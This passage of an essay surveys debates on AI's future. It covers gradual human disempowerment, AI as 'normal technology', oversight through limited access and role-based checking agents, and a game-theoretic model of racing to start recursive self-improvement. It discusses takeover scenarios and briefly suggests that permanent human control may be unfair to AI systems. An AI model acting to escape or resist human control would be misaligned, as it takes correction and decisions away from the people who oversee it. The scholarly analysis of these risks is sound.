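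This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would follow a smooth path, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Strikes work because employers need workers, and that is what would change. Resistance would be most effective while people are still hard to replace, so much depends on whether they see the problem early enough. Some oil-rich countries show that democratic institutions can be weak when a government does not need its people's taxes, though Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, has kept them.

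### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to remain in control. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions use it, and that large changes will take decades. They still put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

One account divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a research breakthrough does little to help organisations and laws adapt faster. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners reorganised the work.

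AI models can be available without being widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recalls Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so a machine can do many of the tasks well without replacing the person.

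The argument about control depends on separating intelligence from power. A system gets power when somebody gives it access, and its owner can limit that access no matter how intelligent the system is. A company could let an agent pay bills of up to $500 and require a person's signature above that. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can work without perfectly aligned AI or scientific breakthroughs. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. California exercised outside control when it barred Waymo from freeways, and it did not have to understand the cars' software to do so.

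They also reject the comparison between an AI and an unaided person, since people are powerful because of their tools and AI is one of them. They consider chess unusual because a computer can win by calculating far more than any person can. They think most tasks aren't like that, and predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2025 persuasion experiment does not test the prediction about persuasion, because someone who changes their mind about a policy is not necessarily acting against their interests. But mathematics and programming have turned out to be more like chess than many people expected.

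AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these limits will not last. The group, which wrote the forecast AI 2027, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, such as regulation or a hospital's unwillingness to change how it works. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) likewise defends the framework with the qualification "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

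Outside obstacles slow down activities that need approval or cooperation much more than they slow down attacks. An AI that designs a drug still has to wait for a clinical trial, but one that finds a flaw in a bank's software can exploit it without the bank's permission.

Slow institutions can also be a danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the technological progress of the last century happens ten times faster. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If technology speeds up and people do not, it is as though everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to slow AI's effects would then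 also slow society's response to those effects.

### A new kind of library, or many new minds?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. They argue that it is a mistake to think of a model as an intelligent agent. Someone who asks a model how to repair a roof is drawing on the knowledge of thousands of roofers, much as a reader in a library would. On this view, the important questions are who profits from the roofers' knowledge, who decides how the model summarises it, and whether everyone starts to get the same answer.

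In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat AGI as a magic substance that will dissolve human institutions, "leaving only pure, undiluted progress". The warning is useful because institutions do a lot that intelligence alone cannot. A court, for instance, settles a dispute partly because both sides accept its authority.

A model can be a way to use human knowledge and also part of a system that acts, so the comparison with a library fits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent can send emails or accept a seller's first offer. The comparison also doesn't account for new results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was not in any library, though it relied on definitions and theorems that people had written down.

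Evans has since moved closer to that position. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) still regard models as a product of human culture, but expect billions of people to live with hundreds of billions of agents. They think the idea of a single machine rising above humanity is almost certainly wrong. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language and writing. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

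They see the same pattern inside language models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning starts to resemble a discussion in which different voices raise doubts and respond to them. In one of their experiments, strengthening this back-and-forth made the model more accurate on hard problems.

Evans and colleagues' proposal for controlling agents is also social. Developers now correct a model much as a parent corrects a child, which the researchers think cannot work for billions of agents. Human societies do not rely on everyone being good. A court can function whoever serves as judge or lawyer, because those roles are defined. Agents could have defined roles too. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, while other systems check the department's AI.

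For this to work, the systems have to make different mistakes. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of stomach ulcers. For decades most doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, and one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. A thousand copies of one model might all have dropped it. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that today's teams of agents are not yet diverse in the way they have in mind.

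Having many AI systems doesn't guarantee that people keep their influence, either. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a single dominant machine, and an economy of competing agents could lead to it faster than a monopoly would. There may also not be many systems for long. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement makes it more likely that a developer a few months ahead of its rival takes everything.

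### What evidence could settle

More evidence would resolve some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure whether companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business, which matters to both Kulveit's and Narayanan's groups. They can test how often models from different developers make the same mistake, which matters to Evans and colleagues. Whether voters will react early enough, as Jedlička expects, is also a question of fact, but no experiment can answer it.

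Other disagreements would remain. Suppose everyone in 2060 is healthy, safe and twice as rich, but AI systems make every important decision and people cannot regain control. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. Someone who cares only about how well people live might be content with it. And if AI systems have interests, permanent human control may be unfair to them.

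Facts and values are harder to separate when people decide which danger to accept. Narayanan warns that many defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and make society less resilient. Deciding whether to adopt such defences requires both a factual estimate of how much power they would concentrate and a value judgement about how much concentration people should tolerate for a given reduction in risk.

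### Should anyone start first?

Deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement is hardest when rivals face the same choice at the same time. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes a working group on AI safety that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different outcomes: a more powerful version of today's AI, machines that run factories and act in the physical world, or an intelligence whose reasons people could no longer follow at all.

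Conitzer then treats the decision as a game between two players, who may be companies or countries. A player who starts RSI gains 1. Each RSI process also causes an expected damage of r to both players, whoever started it. If the damage from two processes adds up, your payoff is:

| | Your rival starts | Your rival does not start |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You do not start | −r | 0 |

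Starting changes your payoff by 1 − r in both columns, so whatever your rival does, you do better by starting if r is below 1 and by not starting if r is above 1. But if you both start, you each get 1 − 2r, which is less than zero when r is above one half. When r is between one half and 1, the game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had started.

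The damage may not add up, however. If RSI is the kind of thing that ends civilisation, the second process cannot end it again. Conitzer's other version assumes that two processes do no more damage than one, so both players get 1 − r if both start. The results for three levels of risk are:

| Risk | If damage adds up | If two processes do no more damage than one |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4 | Both start and gain 1/2 each | Both start and gain 3/4 each |
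| r = 3/4 | Both start and lose 1/2 each | Both start and gain 1/4 each |
| r = 3/2 | Neither starts | Neither starts, or both start and lose 1/2 each |

The last cell has two stable outcomes. If your rival has started, the damage will happen anyway, so you might as well have the benefit. Conitzer compares this to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if one lights some, the other gains nothing by not lighting any. Lighting them would be strange, but the neighbours might do it out of habit if they had always lit small candles and the shop now sold only huge ones. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead.

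The model leaves out, among other things, any loss from falling behind. If there is such a loss, as Ord's point about a winner taking everything suggests, more players will start. Suppose that r is 3/2, the damage adds up, and a player whose rival starts alone loses a further 1. That player then loses 2.5 by holding back and 2 by joining in, so both starting can be a stable outcome even when the technology is very harmful.

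People also disagree about r, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be relative to the benefit. They may disagree about either factor. Someone who puts the probability at 5% and the harm at 30 times the benefit gets 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Someone who accepts the 5% but thinks the benefit is three times as valuable gets 0.5. They have the same beliefs about the technology, but the first would never start alone and the second would.

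The remedy depends on which game the players are in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r at 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by starting even if the other certainly won't, so a promise is not enough and an agreement needs a penalty larger than 1/4. In the flammable house with r at 3/2, trust is enough. A player who starts loses 1/2 for certain, while one who holds back loses 3/2 if the rival starts and nothing otherwise, so holding back is better as long as the player thinks the chance that the rival will start is below one third. Inspections that lower this chance from 50% to 20% would change the decision, even if neither side learned anything new about the risk.
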